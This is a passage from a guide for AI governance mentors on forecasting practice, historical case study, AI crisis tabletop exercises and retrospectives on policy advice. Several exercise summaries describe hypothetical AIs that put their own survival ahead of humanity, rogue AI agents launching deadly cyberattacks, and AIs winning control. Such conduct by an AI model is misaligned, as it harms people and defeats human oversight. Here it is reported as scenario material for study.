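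Historians have proposed a version in which participants cannot know the answer. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest tournaments in which the organisers collect recently released archive documents, describe the background, and ask historians to predict what the documents contain, give their reasons and say how confident they are. To show how archives can overturn a claim, they cite a historian's conclusion that Britain's First World War debts to the United States effectively ceased to be an issue in 1940. Later discoveries in British and American archives showed that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades.

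Gill and colleagues don't report any tournaments, so it is unknown whether tournaments improve judgement. They also suggest that researchers publish predictions of what they will find before visiting an archive or conducting interviews. This takes almost no organising. A mentee studying air-crash investigators for a law on AI incidents could write down what they expect an investigator to say about confidentiality, then compare it with the interview a few days later.

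Websites offer quicker practice on a larger scale. *Introducing Pastcasting* describes a tool that presents old questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Good Judgment Open. Users forecast from a date before the answer was known, search for information published up to that date, and immediately see how they compared with the crowd at the time. They can skip questions whose answers they remember. *Calibration practice* recommends the simpler method of filtering Metaculus for resolved questions.

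Hiding later information is difficult because a website may update an article without changing its date. The pastcasting tool retrieves old copies of pages from the Internet Archive to avoid this, but the process is slow, so some users rely on search results, which are more likely to reveal later information. One user found that the descriptions of two out of 30 questions revealed the answer. Another was misled by remembering that an event had happened but not that it came after the deadline.

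Developers of AI forecasters have had to take stricter precautions. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a test in which AI systems research 1,907 resolved questions using a frozen copy of the internet. Even then, one question can reveal the answer to another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of asking who will win an election and then who will win the primaries. A mentor should therefore ask questions in the order they resolved, and reveal each answer only after the mentee has finished everything before it.

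### Why one case is not enough

Two other American cases complicate the lesson someone might draw from the chip controls alone, that export controls work when a few allies cooperate. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software, but programmers abroad could write their own and copy it freely, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions. In 1999 Congress placed commercial satellites under military export rules. European manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts, and the United States relaxed the rules about 15 years later.

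All three cases involve the availability of foreign substitutes, but it differed in each. Anyone with a computer could write substitute encryption software, a few established companies could make satellites, and only ASML supplied the most advanced chipmaking machines. A mentee who has compared all three is more likely to ask who else could make the product, how soon, and with whose parts.

Cognitive flexibility theory, which grew out of research on medical training, concerns subjects like AI governance, where cases that share a name differ in irregular ways. *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, from the business publication Commoncog, explains that, according to the theory, experts in these subjects reason by combining pieces of many earlier cases, and general principles mislead people who apply them without regard to context. Learners should therefore study varied cases in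 full detail. The article adds that this is very inefficient when a subject follows clear rules. For example, a mentee can learn how Congress overrides a veto without studying ten cases.

An experiment on negotiation suggests that learners should also compare the cases directly. Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999), in *Analogical encoding facilitates knowledge transfer in negotiation*, gave management students two cases that illustrated the same strategy. Students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in a later negotiation as students who studied them separately. The students applied the strategy soon afterwards to a similar problem, so the gain might be smaller for a mentee who moves from satellites to AI. Still, putting two cases side by side and asking why they turned out differently takes little extra effort.

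The choice of cases can introduce bias. The policies people remember tend to be disasters or triumphs, and a mentee who studies only those will expect dramatic results from policies that usually have modest ones. Hogarth and colleagues describe the same error in journalists who look for the causes of business success by studying only successful businesses, even though failed companies may have done the same things.

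A mentor can avoid this by drawing cases from a list compiled before the results were known, such as every final rule an agency published in 2015. Many of these cases will be dull, but a rule that companies quietly followed, or that an agency never enforced, is a better guide to what usually happens than a famous failure.

### Tabletop exercises on AI

A mentee can't learn from past cases how governments would respond to AI systems that don't exist yet. In a tabletop exercise, players act as governments, companies and other groups in an imagined crisis. They decide what to do, and a facilitator rules on the results.

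*Intelligence Rising* is one of the best documented simulation games. Teams play governments and AI companies that compete, negotiate and invest in research over several rounds. Drawing on facilitators' experience of 43 games, 15 of them mostly with trainees, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report that races between companies or countries repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile.

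The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote *AI 2027*, runs a shorter exercise for 8 to 14 people. According to its *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours, and the scenario begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The project has run it more than 30 times, with players including AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence, all involve cyberattacks, and a few lead to world war.

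RAND's exercises are easier to fit into a fellowship, because they take two hours and players need no preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players act as the President's senior security advisers and must recommend a response without knowing who is behind the attack. The scenario then moves forward a week, and they learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their original advice.

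Players wanted to confront China if it had launched the attack, but to cooperate closely with it if a rogue AI had. They could not do both, so some looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. A mentee whose memo assumes that the government will know the source of an attack would discover this weakness within an hour.

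Exercises are good at exposing gaps like that. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. In the second round, a rival model appeared that anyone could download, so the government's influence over the original developer no longer helped much. A mentee who had proposed working through the developer would need another plan.

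### Whose assumptions decide the ending

In a simulated crisis, the other players' reactions are real, though they are reacting to a game. The consequences are set by the designers, the facilitator or a roll of the dice. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls playing the AI in the AI Futures Project's exercise. The AI's abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, with each half-hour round covering a few months. He rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and the result was an AI that put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

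The designers chose the pace of such a game, and that pace might convince a player that governments will have only months to react. But the designers' own review found that measurable progress in 2025 had been slower than in their scenario. Different assumptions can also change the ending. In one variant of the exercise, a US government determined to pause AI succeeded easily, while in another, China was equally determined but had less leverage, and the AIs won.

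After an exercise, the mentor can list the four or five turning points and ask what decided each one. If the players chose to break a treaty, they can discuss their reasons. If the facilitator ruled that inspectors would miss a hidden data centre, the mentee has learned only the facilitator's opinion about inspections and should look for evidence elsewhere. Facilitators have to make many such rulings within seconds, so even a careful facilitator will make some rulings they would not defend the next day.

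The players' choices may also be unrealistic. *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (Downes-Martin, 2009) cites research showing that people are poor at predicting their own decisions in imagined circumstances. A mentee who plays the commerce secretary must also predict somebody else's decisions. Former officials can correct some of these errors, which is one reason RAND recruits them.

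The Hoover Institution therefore advises using wargames to understand why people make certain choices, not to predict how a crisis will end. That may be slightly too strict, since role-play has predicted some real outcomes better than other methods. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared ways of predicting the outcomes of six real conflicts. People who only read a description were right 28% of the time and game theorists 37%, while groups who acted out the conflict reached the real outcome 64% of the time. Role-play seems to help people see how opponents will respond to each other. However, those conflicts had a few parties and a short list of possible decisions, whereas an exercise about superintelligence also depends on technology that nobody has observed.

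### What people learn from simulated experience

Simulations teach most reliably when their designers know the right answer. In 2011 Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer gave people seven well-known probability problems, such as the chance that two members of a group share a birthday. People usually get these wrong from a written description alone, but participants could also run a simulator that produced one outcome after another. Even those with little statistical training then gave accurate answers, and Hogarth and colleagues add that participants were confident in their answers. In a second experiment, simulated outcomes helped people interpret a statistical analysis of investments.

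A mentee can use a spreadsheet in the same way to see how noisy feedback can mislead. Suppose one adviser's recommendations succeed 60% of the time and another's 45%, and each adviser is judged on ten recommendations. In about a third of simulated careers, the worse adviser will do at least as well as the better one. Seeing this repeatedly may be more persuasive than reading about sample sizes. A mentee can't use this method to learn how often AI treaties fail, because nobody knows what probability to enter.

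Games can also teach people to recognise known dangers. Ofcom (2025), the British communications regulator, randomly assigned 4,201 adults to play a game about romance fraud, read guidance or read about something unrelated. It found the game highly effective. Studies of games about fake news have had more mixed results. The designers of all these games knew which messages were fraudulent or false, whereas a facilitator who tells players that their treaty has collapsed doesn't know whether it really would.

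There is little evidence on whether AI exercises improve players' later judgement. The AI Futures Project says many participants found its exercise helpful, and the account of *Intelligence Rising* relies on facilitators' impressions of what players learned. People may enjoy an exercise and remember it vividly, yet become more confident in a mistaken view.

Edward Parson judged simulation games unsuitable for most experiments because researchers can't repeat them under controlled conditions, according to *Parson: What Can You Learn from a Game?* (2007), which summarises his 1996 book chapter. AI players might help. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes open-ended wargames in which people play with or against language models. A mentee could use such a system to replay a crisis with one assumption changed, though the models' behaviour would be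 another assumption to question.

Researchers could test how an exercise affects its players without making every game identical. A fellowship could randomly assign half its fellows to play in the exercise and half to spend the same time reading about the scenario, then score both groups on related forecasts over the following months. With 15 fellows in each group, the test would reliably detect only a very large benefit, of about one standard deviation. Detecting a benefit of 0.41 standard deviations, the average effect in the meta-analysis of feedback, would require more than 90 fellows in each group, so several programmes would have to pool their results.

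## Looking back at past forecasts and recommendations

When results arrive, a mentee can compare them with their own expectations and try to work out why those were right or wrong. In a retrospective, they do this in a fixed order, because knowing the outcome makes it hard to judge what they should have expected beforehand.

### The order of a retrospective

Suppose it is July 2027, and no congressional committee has approved an AI testing bill. In December 2026, our mentee forecast a 55% chance that a committee would approve one by 30 June. The retrospective has six steps.

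1. Reopen the original record before reading about the results. The mentee probably knows the result already, so it helps to write down the probability they remember giving before they open the file.
2. State what happened, using the source named in the record. "No committee approved such a bill" is a result, whereas "Congress lost interest" is an explanation and belongs in the fourth step.
3. Judge the reasoning on what was knowable at the time. The mentee could have looked up how long new committees usually take to approve their first bill, but could not have known that a committee chair would fall ill in April.
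4. List rival explanations. Perhaps the leaders feared a veto, the hearings overran, or companies lobbied against the bill. For each one, the mentee notes what evidence would support it over the others.
5. Estimate the counterfactual. For a forecast, the mentee asks how likely approval would have been if the chair had stayed healthy. For a recommendation, they ask what would have happened if nobody had given the advice. A range such as 40–70% is more honest than a single number.
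6. Write down one change of practice. "Check how long new committees take" is small enough to do next time, but a list of ten lessons will probably change nothing.

The third step matters because the quality of the reasoning doesn't always match the quality of the result. At the success rates invented earlier, 60% for sound advice and 45% for unsound advice, a set of 100 sound and 100 unsound recommendations would include about 40 sound ones that failed and 45 unsound ones that succeeded.

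| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 60 cases: keep the method | 40 cases: keep the method, but look for a cue you missed |
| Unsound reasoning | 45 cases: change the method despite the success | 55 cases: change the method |

Someone who judged the reasoning by the result alone would be wrong in 85 of the 200 cases. The 45 lucky successes are the easiest to overlook, since few people investigate a success.

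### Why the ending looks obvious

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes experiments with students in Israel. Some read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. Others read the same account with an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes, true or false, as what had happened.

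Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who read, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who did not know the outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons using four events. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

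The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students read in the account that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. They rated the relevance of this fact 5.8 out of 7 if they thought the British had won, and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had. A mentee may similarly wonder how they overlooked a news story that seemed important only after the bill failed.

Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. Fischhoff asked another group to answer as if they did not know what had happened, but learning the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. In a related study, people forecast events during President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their forecasts. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving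 higher probabilities than they actually had.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 research have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success (890 participants, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations) and two failures. But researchers have found hindsight bias in many other experiments and real settings over fifty years, and warning people about it has little effect, so mentees should assume that they have it too.

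A dated record stops the mentee from misremembering the probability they gave, because they can read that it was 55%. It does less to protect their judgement of the reasoning from hindsight. It shows which facts they thought important, but not whether a fact they left out should have seemed important at the time. Someone who has not yet heard the result can judge that better.

### Why a good result flatters a decision

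Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result even when the result provides no further information about the quality of the decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose heart surgery for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the odds were the same. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

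Each student saw both versions of every case, and many said they had repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect look smaller. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. People who read the version with the successful outcome rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than people who read the version with the failure, depending on whether the physician or the patient had made the decision. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was 0.64 standard deviations.

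Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a reviewer who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably suspect that a disaster followed from a bad decision. A dated record reduces this guesswork because it shows the evidence and the odds as the mentee saw them.

Judging the reasoning before there is a result is safer still. When the mentee files the record, the mentor can take ten minutes to grade the argument and note its weakest point. In a retrospective two years later, they can compare the result with a grade that it could not have influenced.

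### What studies of debriefs show

The US Army has held after-action reviews, or debriefs, for decades. Participants discuss a recent exercise or operation and work out what to do differently. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, which they equate to about 25%. A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur covered 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. It found an average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations across several measures of training success, including attitudes as well as performance.

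These are large effects, but they mostly come from tasks with quick results. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies of Keiser and Arthur's work, most of the research comes from the military and healthcare, and most of the rigorous studies took place in training. In one, young doctors practised resuscitating a simulated newborn. They could see within minutes whether they had succeeded, and they didn't have to rule out outside causes such as an election. A fellowship shouldn't expect a 25% improvement from reviewing a policy memo two years later.

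Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a discussion as a debrief only if it covered specific events, participants actively worked out their own lessons, the aim was learning rather than evaluation, and there were at least two sources of information. This excludes much of what mentees do alone or with a mentor, such as keeping a private diary or listening to a coach explain how to improve. In a retrospective, the mentee should therefore speak first, and the mentor should bring information the mentee lacks.

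Keiser and Arthur found that objective records, such as a video or documents, made debriefs more effective overall, but mattered less when an expert led an individual's debrief. They also found that loosely structured debriefs could work as well as highly structured ones. The case for following the six steps in a fixed order therefore comes from the experiments on hindsight and outcome bias, not from research on debriefs.

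A fellowship can most easily use this evidence by holding debriefs on events that finish quickly, such as a meeting with a congressional office. Participants usually discuss what they expected, what happened, what went well and why, and what they could improve. A mentee may learn more about briefing officials from a fifteen-minute debrief the same afternoon than from a long review a year later.

### Finding out whether advice had any influence

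Reviewing a past recommendation also requires checking whether anyone acted because of it. There is only one Congress, so there is no control group. Evaluators of public programmes have two methods for this situation, both using evidence from within the single case.

In process tracing, the reviewer writes out how a report would have influenced a policy, then looks for the evidence this would have left. The most useful evidence is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others. The table uses invented findings and probabilities to illustrate this for the 2024 report on checking the location of AI chips and the Chip Security Act that followed in 2025. It shows how each finding would change the view of a reviewer who starts with a 50% probability that the report influenced the Act.

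| Finding | Chance if the report influenced the bill | Chance if it did not | New probability of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill requires some kind of location check | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| The report's writers say that Congress used their work | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| While drafting the bill, an aide emailed the writers to ask how the timing check works | 40% | 2% | 95% |
| A full search finds no such email | 60% | 98% | 38% |
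| A draft from before the report contains the same provision | 3% | 30% | 9% |

The email would be close to proof of influence, but its absence would not prove the opposite, because an aide could have read the report without writing to anyone. The earlier draft would nearly rule out influence. A reviewer can't treat every row as independent evidence, since some findings may share a source. If an aide tells the writers that their report mattered and the writers repeat it, the two statements count as one piece of evidence.

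In contribution analysis, which the evaluator John Mayne developed around 2000, the reviewer assumes that several causes were at work. They set out each link between the advice and the result, gather evidence for every link, and do the same for the other possible causes. They then write a short account of what the advice probably added, find the weakest point in that account, and collect more evidence on it.

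For the chip report, the links might be that aides read it, became convinced that location checks were feasible, and put them in the bill, and the committee then kept them. The last link partly holds, because timed messages survived as one option in the committee's version. News of smuggling could also have led to the bill. The White House's call for location checks came after lawmakers had introduced the bill, so it could not have been a cause. The first link, that aides read the report, is the weakest. A reviewer should ask the aides where the idea came from before mentioning the report, because people may agree out of politeness that a visitor's work was helpful.

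If the interviews went well, the reviewer might conclude that the report provided the technical detail and that the smuggling stories made the issue seem urgent. This would help the reviewer understand what influenced the policy, but not whether the policy was good.

### Responsible scaling policies, three years on

A responsible scaling policy is an AI company's commitment to test its models for dangerous abilities as they become more powerful, and to hold back if its safety measures are inadequate. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, after working on the idea with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Have we already lost?* (April 2026), a series of posts, looks back at the strategy behind these policies. Its author co-wrote the post that proposed them and now thinks the original vision seems unlikely to work.

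The author quotes the original proposal, which is good practice. Under it, companies would halt development if tests found dangerous capabilities and continue if the worries proved overblown. In the wider plan of 2024, such commitments would give AI systems time to help solve the remaining safety problems. The author assumed that an immediate halt to AI development was infeasible but that companies might agree to conditional limits.

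However, the author reconstructed that wider plan from memory, and one reader objected that it had been one group's plan, not the whole field's. The series also gives the date of Anthropic's first policy as 2024 instead of 2023. This error is harmless, but it shows why a reviewer should start from documents rather than memory.

Other companies adopted similar policies, but most were looser than Anthropic's, and many did not mention withdrawing a model. The author thinks xAI has plausibly violated its own policy already, and Anthropic made its policy much less strict in 2026.

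Some of the idea has become law. California's SB 53 requires leading AI companies to publish a safety policy, and New York's RAISE Act requires the policy to be detailed from 2027. But Brundage complains in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that the policy can still be "detailed garbage", and that nobody outside a company has to check whether it follows its policy. The companies' promise to the White House to hire external auditors is voluntary.

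In April 2026 Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from public release because people might use it to exploit weaknesses in software. The policies were supposed to produce this kind of caution, though delaying a release is less drastic than halting development. Anthropic might have done the same without a policy, so a reviewer would need evidence to credit the policy, such as an internal document that cites one of its thresholds.

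**Was the advice wrong?** Companies may be unable to keep such commitments while their rivals press ahead, so that even a company that believes in them eventually weakens them. Anthropic's retreat fits this explanation. The pressure was also foreseeable, since Brundage writes that he and his colleagues had argued for years that AI companies often have incentives to cut corners.

**Was the advice badly carried out?** Many companies never promised to stop under any conditions, so they never fully tried the advice. But vague drafting was probably not the main problem, because the strictest policy did not survive. Events outside the companies also contributed. AI advanced faster than the plan allowed for, and the Trump administration opposed much of the safety agenda. Nobody could have known in 2023 who would win the next election, but the plan could have included a fallback for a government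 that opposed it.

**Was it the best advice available?** One commentator has suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind should have agreed to use the same independent tests and to stop together at the same threshold. None of the three would have had to fear falling behind the other two, but xAI, Meta and Chinese developers could have carried on. The commentator also conceded that a fight inside OpenAI over such a commitment would have required outside pressure, which may have been scarce. Binding law was also difficult to enact. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

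It is unclear whether companies' early voluntary safety policies helped or hindered binding regulation. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, write that the European Union's code of practice for AI models built on commitments leading companies made at earlier summits to adopt safety frameworks. Without the first voluntary policies, regulators might have had no model to copy. But the policies may also have made binding rules seem less urgent.

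On this evidence, the policies were a reasonable first step and possibly the best one available in 2023, but relying on them as the main restraint was a mistake. A mentee could apply this lesson by writing down, whenever they recommend a voluntary commitment, who would notice if a company weakened it and what consequences the company would face.

The series also has a part on reasons for optimism, which many retrospectives on failed plans lack. *Have we already lost?* notes that Anthropic had become more competitive than people expected in 2024, that government AI safety institutes had mostly survived, and that methods for controlling AI models had kept working at higher levels of capability than some had predicted. Several incidents of autonomous AI hacking soon made the last point harder to defend. Retrospectives, like forecasts, therefore need to be dated and reviewed later.

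### Other people's retrospectives

In January 2025, Velasco and colleagues, a group led from Oxford University's Martin School, advised governments on the future of the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Eighteen months later, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed that advice one recommendation at a time.

| Advice in January 2025 | Situation in July 2026 |
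|---|---|
| Choose hosts two years in advance | Hosts announced through 2028 |
| Keep a small core staff from one summit to the next | Secretariat still ad hoc |
| Let a committee of leading AI countries plan the main agenda over several years | Hosts still drive the agenda |
| Separate talks on advanced AI from a wider track on public benefits | Participation has grown, and the review argues for two tracks again |

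This format is easy to copy because the original advice was public and specific. It also makes it easy to take credit for decisions the advice didn't influence. Governments may have named future hosts early for their own reasons, so a reviewer would have to trace the decision before crediting the memo.

The 2026 review responds to the slow progress by arguing again for most of the original advice. That may be right, since nobody has tried a permanent secretariat and seen it fail. But the lack of adoption is also evidence that the advice may not be feasible. Host governments may like controlling the agenda. If so, a proposal to take that control away needs to offer them something in return. Before repeating advice that nobody followed, mentees should ask themselves what would persuade them to drop it.

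An outside organisation can do the counting instead, and it has less reason to be generous than one assessing its own recommendations. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that most of the 103 recommendations in the White House's 2025 plan had seen progress, but that agencies were still working on tangible results in areas such as energy and infrastructure. However, "progress" can include a lot of activity that has not yet changed anything.

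Brundage begins his own review by quoting his claim from late 2024 that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. The country didn't get it, but this doesn't show that he was wrong, because he was saying what the country needed rather than forecasting what it would do. If he had also given a probability that Congress would act in time, he could have learned something about his political judgement.

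Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and in AI governance, has written a much broader retrospective on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He argues that the field set out to advance safety faster than AI capabilities but did the reverse, partly because it courted prestigious people and institutions. For example, in 2017 the funder Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had warned about the risks much earlier. The OpenAI grant looked like a 3% addition to the $1 billion that donors had pledged, but OpenAI reportedly received only $133 million in donations, so the grant made up more than a fifth of the total.

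Ngo names people, decisions and sums of money, so others can correct him. He includes his own mistakes and discloses that he now works in the branch of research he considers most reliably good. But he published the text without first showing it to most of the people he discusses, so readers have mainly his account of their motives.

Critics mostly disputed his claims about what would have happened otherwise. One noted that MIRI had itself once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and argued that a larger grant might have paid for that project. Another suggested that capabilities were easier to advance than safety, so the outcome does not prove that anyone chose badly. A third asked whether the world would be better off if a less cautious company had taken Anthropic's place.

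Ngo's reply to this kind of objection is partly moral. If two groups contribute to a harm that either would have caused alone, he holds both responsible. That may be a good rule for assigning blame, but a funder deciding what to do next still needs to know what a different grant would have changed.

### How retrospectives go wrong

People prefer to review their successes. As with historical cases, the mentor can avoid this bias by choosing a selection rule before anyone looks up the results, such as reviewing every third recommendation from a given round.

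Blame makes people hide the information a retrospective needs. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli cite research on workplace appraisals in which people who feared punishment became defensive and shared less. This makes it awkward for a mentor who will soon write a job reference to lead the retrospective. Another researcher could lead it, or the mentor could promise to leave what was discussed out of the reference. Fischhoff adds that some failures are inevitable when information is limited, so punishing people for them without improving the system they worked in is unfair and self-defeating. The notes should still record avoidable mistakes, such as a mentee proposing to amend a law they never read.

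People can also draw too strong a lesson from one dramatic case. ShadowBox Training's *6 Principles of Effective Feedback* warns that trainees may overlearn from how an enemy behaved in a single exercise, because outcomes are memorable even when the reasons for them are unclear. The company sells training, but its warning fits the laboratory evidence on people who abandon good rules after a few misses. A mentee whose bill died because of one hostile senator might spend years building relationships with senators, even though most bills die in committee. Mentees can note how many cases support each lesson, and they should treat a lesson with only one as a guess to test on their next few projects.

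The hardest problem for a short fellowship is that fellows leave before most results arrive. The programme can remedy this by keeping a copy of the dated predictions and recommendations of every fellow in a cohort, and checking them after, say, six months, one year and three years. If 30 fellows each leave ten claims and four in ten resolve within a year, the programme will have 120 results from one cohort, though many of them will be related.

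Looking up the results is better than relying on a survey of former fellows, because those with good news are more likely to reply. Suppose 18 of the 30 fellows answer, and 12 of them report that an official used their work. The success rate among those who replied is 67%, but the rate among all 30 could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on the 12 who did not answer. For questions that only the fellows can answer, such as who asked for a briefing, the programme should report how many people replied.

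New fellows could do much of the checking as part of their training. Each would receive an old memo and its record without the results, grade the reasoning, and forecast what happened. They would then look up the results and send them to the former fellow who wrote the memo, with one suggested change of practice. The former fellow would get feedback from someone who judged the argument before learning how it turned out, and the new fellow would get a past case obscure enough that they probably wouldn't already know the outcome. Mentors, who stay from one round to the next, would see how the advice they approved had turned out. This would take each new fellow perhaps a day, though nobody appears to have tested it.
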